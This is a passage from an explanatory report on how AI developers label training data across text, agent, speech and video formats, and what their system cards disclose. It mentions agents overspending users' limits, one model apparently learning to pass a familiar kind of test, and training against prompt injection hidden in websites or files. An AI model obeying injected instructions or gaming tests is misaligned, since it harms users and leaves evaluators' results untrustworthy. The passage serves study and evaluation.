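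Transfer is implausible when the quality exists only in the new format. No amount of text can teach a reward model which of two pauses sounds hostile, or whether a dog's legs move naturally. Many behaviours have parts of both kinds:

| Behaviour | What text can teach | What needs examples in the new format |
|---|---|---|
| An agent asks before paying | Why the user's approval matters | Recognizing which click commits the money |
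| A voice assistant does not pressure a customer | Which arguments are manipulative | Which tones are manipulative |
| A speech model protects a child | What advice suits a child | Noticing a child's voice and acting on it |
| A video generator avoids deception | Which requests to refuse | Whether a finished clip could mislead viewers |
| A long report stays faithful to its sources | Why it must not invent facts | Keeping facts consistent over many pages |

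A developer can divide its labeling budget the same way, using text labels to teach the principle and the more expensive labels mainly to teach the model to recognize when it applies. For the agent in the first row, raters could label only the steps around payments instead of whole trajectories, provided they also see the user's original instructions.

### Testing transfer on cases kept out of training

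A developer who wants to use chat data to teach an agent to respect spending limits can test whether this works before deciding how many agent labels to buy.

1. Write the agent test cases first, and keep them away from the people and models that produce the training data. Some cases should resemble the training examples, such as a hotel booking over budget. Others should apply the same principle in a distant setting, such as an agent that uses up a colleague's computing allowance.
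2. Make four copies of the same starting model. Give one no extra training, one the new chat data, one the same amount of ordinary chat, and one some agent data. The ordinary chat shows whether any extra training would have helped.
3. Run every copy on the agent test cases, with approved purchases as the harmless controls, and score its actions.
4. Calculate the share recovered, using the reduction in failures in place of the gain in accuracy.
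5. Repeat the test after all later training, because reinforcement learning on other tasks may weaken the behaviour.

In Anthropic's experiments, training on the largest agent dataset cut misbehaviour from 22% to about 1%, a reduction of 21 points. Training on chat advice achieved about the same reduction. Without the rewriting step, chat advice cut the rate by only 3 points, 14% of the reduction achieved with agent data.

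Smaller improvements take more test cases to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 22% to 3%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 44 cases per copy. A drop from 22% to 15% takes about 480. The cases should be different situations, not repeats of a few.

The developer should report results for the similar and distant cases separately. Improvement on only the similar cases suggests that the model has learned to handle a familiar kind of test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have done. The developer should then make the chat data more varied or add clearer reasons to it, and try again.

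Each time the developer changes the training data in response to the results, the test cases become a less reliable check, so the developer should keep a final set that nobody uses until the training method is settled. If training on chat data also works on that set, the developer can use most of its agent labels for the parts of the behaviour that can't be learned from text. Otherwise, it will also need agent data to teach the principle.

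## Judging a developer's coverage from what it publishes

Only the developer can run those training experiments. A customer or regulator has to rely mainly on the system card or model card that the developer releases with a model to describe its training and test results. The latest cards report many tests of agents, but their descriptions of training data don't break down preference labels by format.

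### A procedure for outside readers

1. List the formats that the product accepts and the ones it produces. A model that listens but answers in writing needs no labels for its tone of voice.
2. Collect the card, the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires, and any research posts on how the developer trained the model. Check which version each document covers.
3. Find what the developer says about post-training, the stage that follows general training and normally includes preference labels. Copy the exact words.
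4. Mark each format as human labels, AI feedback, automatic checks, transfer or not stated. If the developer mentions human labels without naming a format, record that too.
5. Look for a test of behaviour in the same format. A test of skill doesn't count.

One format may need several marks. For example, a developer can use human labels to teach an agent to be honest and an automatic check to teach it to stay within a spending limit.

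### What the current documents disclose

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages but has only two sentences on crowd workers. It lists their work as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" but doesn't specify the formats. The card also reviews computer-use environments from the training data, so training included agent tasks. Since "Claude outputs text only", Anthropic has no spoken answers or generated videos to label.

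Version 5.2 followed in November, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between its card's training section and earlier ones. Anthropic disclosed in its research post on Claude 4 that most of the alignment data was chat, which is more than outsiders can learn about formats from these cards.

The short training section in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning but not human labels. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI gives more detail about one behaviour, resisting malicious instructions hidden in websites or files, which it taught by training the model against attacks written by another model.

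OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, a billion images, and a million hours each of audio and video. These figures cover all the training material, most of which raters probably never saw. The model also received some of the audio and video as transcripts, which leave out tone.

OpenAI adds that it uses synthetic data for "domains, languages, tasks, or formats" where specialized data is "comparatively scarce". This is consistent with the claim that some formats have less data, but OpenAI does not say which formats or mention cost as a reason.

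According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, post-training used instruction data, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives the same description for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, which includes chat models, image generators and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a voice model. From this description, a reader cannot tell whether anyone listened to the voice model's answers before choosing between them.

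The word "annotated" can be misleading in documentation for a video generator, because it may refer to captions rather than preference labels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes training clips annotated with text captions, which describe a clip's content but don't indicate whether it is better than another clip. The card's data section doesn't mention preferences. The SkyReels-V2 paper is more informative because it describes the semi-automatic pipeline that produces its motion preference data.

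The clearest statement about transfer to speech comes from OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. OpenAI reported that refusals trained in text carried over to audio. In its tests, 95% of written responses and 93% of spoken ones avoided unsafe content. The testers generated the spoken requests with speech software, so the result may not hold for real voices with emotion or background noise. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on problems specific to sound, such as requests to identify a person by their voice.

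The table applies the procedure to these documents.

| Product | Format | What the developer discloses | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not specified | "Preference selection" by crowd workers | Human labels, format not stated |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Agent trajectories | Computer-use environments in training | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Short text | Reinforcement learning | Not stated |
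| GPT-6 Astra | Agent trajectories | Training against a model's attacks | Scoring method not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Audio and video input | Over a million hours of each | Not stated |
| Gemini 3 Pro family | Not specified | "Human-preference data" | Human labels, format not stated |
| Gemini Omni Flash | Video with sound | Captioned clips | Not stated |
| SkyReels-V2 | Video | Semi-automatic motion preferences | Partly human, partly automatic |
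| GPT-4o (2024) | Speech | Text refusals carried over | Transfer |

Claude's computer-use environments count as "not stated" because an environment can use a program, a model or a person to score the agent. GPT-6 Astra's training against attacks is similar. A model wrote the attacks, but OpenAI doesn't say what judged the responses.

These marks will go out of date quickly, so a buyer should repeat the procedure for the exact version it plans to use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on November 17 with its own section on data and training. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index page, lists cards for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on October 13, and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, updated on November 5.

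The main card may also be the wrong place to look. Google DeepMind has a separate card for its Gemini 3.8 Audio models, updated on September 24. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the GPT-6.2 card has a section on safeguards for realtime models. Someone assessing a voice assistant should start with documents like these.

### Finding a test in the same format

Developers disclose much more about how they test agents than how they train them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult agent conversations drawn from real use and scored its actions as well as its final response.

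OpenAI also reports chat tests, but the two sets use different conversations, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the gap between formats. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often than those models did. Each result compares new and old models within one format, so together they don't show that chat is now the weaker format. Comparing the formats requires a test with matched requests in both.

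Readers need to check what a long-document test measures. Anthropic lists its long-context test under capabilities. A model could do well on such a test by finding facts in a long file, yet still leave an embarrassing fact out of its summary.

A good score is also weaker evidence if the model practised on similar cases. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a roughly 18-fold drop in the rate of successful attacks. But it used GPT-Red, an automated attack method, in both training and testing. Its jailbreak test is less affected by this problem, because half the prompts came from an attacking model that had not produced any training data.

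OpenAI revised the card on September 9 to explain how its alignment tests related to training, including which ones it had built after training. This information is worth looking for in any card. If a developer doesn't provide it, outside tests such as VoxSafeBench can help.

### Open weights do not mean open labels

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its developer does not necessarily disclose more about labels than the developer of a closed model. Google describes post-training for its open-weight Gemma 4 models in the same words it uses for the closed Gemini 3 Pro family. The chipmaker NVIDIA lists the labeling method for Gemma 4's training data as "Undisclosed" in its online catalogue.

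Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* scored Google 0 for disclosing how it acquires data. Google had mentioned "human preference and tool-use data", but naming a kind of data doesn't explain how the company obtained it. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, likewise lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Some smaller open projects publish much more. The Skywork team, for example, gave enough detail for an outsider to estimate its labeling costs. But Lambert points out that no open model comes with fully open human preference data.

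Open weights are more useful for studying behaviour. Gupta and colleagues needed access to the models' internals to measure and restore the refusal signal, and outsiders don't have that access to a model offered only through its developer's service. But outsiders can't tell from the weights or such experiments how many labels the developer bought or what it paid.

### What a document cannot settle

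When a developer's document doesn't mention a kind of data, that is weak evidence that the developer doesn't use it. The EU summary, dated one day before the GPT-6 Astra card, states that OpenAI and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 mentioned information from "human trainers and researchers", but the training section of the Astra card does not include that phrase. A reader who compared only the two cards might think that OpenAI had stopped using human trainers.

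Google's wording has also become less specific. Google DeepMind described the post-training data for Gemini 2.5 Flash as multimodal and said it included "human preference and tool-use data". The description for Gemini 3 Pro omits both "multimodal" and "tool-use". Google is much more likely to have shortened the sentence than to have stopped training its models to use tools.

The same general statement can be true of very different datasets. Suppose one developer has a million preference labels for text and none for speech, while another has 500,000 for each. Both could truthfully write that they trained a multimodal model with human feedback. A customer buying a voice assistant should ask how many of the labels came from people who heard the answers.

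A good test result doesn't show which kind of training produced it. An agent that asks before paying may have learned this from human labels, an automatic check or chat examples. Instructions or filters added to the finished product can also improve the result. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on its Claude website improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. OpenAI ran its main safety tests without such product-level safeguards, so those scores are better evidence of what the model itself learned.

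Bad results are just as hard to trace to a shortage of labels, because a developer can have plenty of labels and still teach a model the wrong behaviour, as happened with the smart copiers.

### Figures that would test the cost explanation

To test whether cost makes labels scarce, outsiders would need the number of usable human labels, the hours raters spent on them, and the total spending for each format. They would also need each format's share of product use, to rule out low demand as the cause.

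With the budget formula, these figures could help separate the effect of cost from that of demand. Suppose the price of an agent label halves while text prices and both formats' importance stay the same. With b = 0.5, a developer following the formula would buy 59% more agent labels per text label. If the developer's actual ratio rose by about that much, cost had probably been limiting the number of agent labels. If it stayed the same, habit or a shortage of qualified raters would be a better explanation.

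If agents instead became twice as important relative to text while prices stayed the same, the formula would give the same 59% rise. A reader therefore can't tell from label counts alone whether costs fell or demand grew. Figures from several years would be much more useful than a single year's, especially if prices and use changed at different times.

The counts should be broken down by major behaviour as well as by format. AI feedback and automatic checks need their own totals, because millions of cheap machine judgments could hide a fall in human ones if they were all counted together.

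Developers could add these figures to documents they already publish. *Locating Risk* (2025), a paper on the risks that content workers face, describes three existing templates: model cards, datasheets for datasets, and CrowdWorkSheets, which covers annotators' perspectives and the details of their tasks. The EU summary has a row for each modality, but it has none for agent trajectories and doesn't cover preference labels.

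The ranges on the EU form would also be too wide for this purpose. The middle range is 10,000 to a million hours for audio and a billion to 10 trillion tokens for text.

Even if a developer reported its label counts and spending in tenfold ranges, readers could not work out the price of a label. Suppose it reports 1,000 to 10,000 agent labels and spending of $100,000 to $1 million. Each label could have cost from $10 to $1,000. If it reports the same spending range for 100,000 to a million text labels, each of those could have cost from $0.10 to $10. An agent label could therefore cost the same as a text label or 10,000 times as much.

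Developers could avoid this by publishing the average price of a usable label. A developer that wants to keep its prices secret could publish rater hours per label instead. In the earlier worked example, agent labels took 30 times as many hours as text labels, so readers would see much of the cost difference without learning anyone's pay or the vendor's margin.

### Why developers withhold these details

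OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 cited competition and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding details of the model's data and training methods. Anthropic calls its training data a "proprietary mix", which also suggests a commercial reason. A detailed breakdown could show rivals which behaviours a company was working on, and vendors may not want customers to see what others paid.

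These reasons are stronger for some details than for others. Publishing an exact grading rule could help people get around it, and publishing the instructions given to raters could save a competitor months of work. A rounded count of speech labels, such as 50,000, would reveal far less, and the safety argument for withholding it is especially weak because the number wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

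If a company disclosed that it had almost no labels for long agent tasks, attackers might try those tasks first. But its customers would also learn where to be careful, and attackers can find weak spots without the disclosure by trying the product.

A developer that won't publish the figures could show them to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. This would help the reviewer judge claims that depend on how the developer trained its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, claims that the company's training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced severe misalignment that the company doesn't know about. A reviewer could judge that claim better by checking which agent behaviours the training covered and what scored them.
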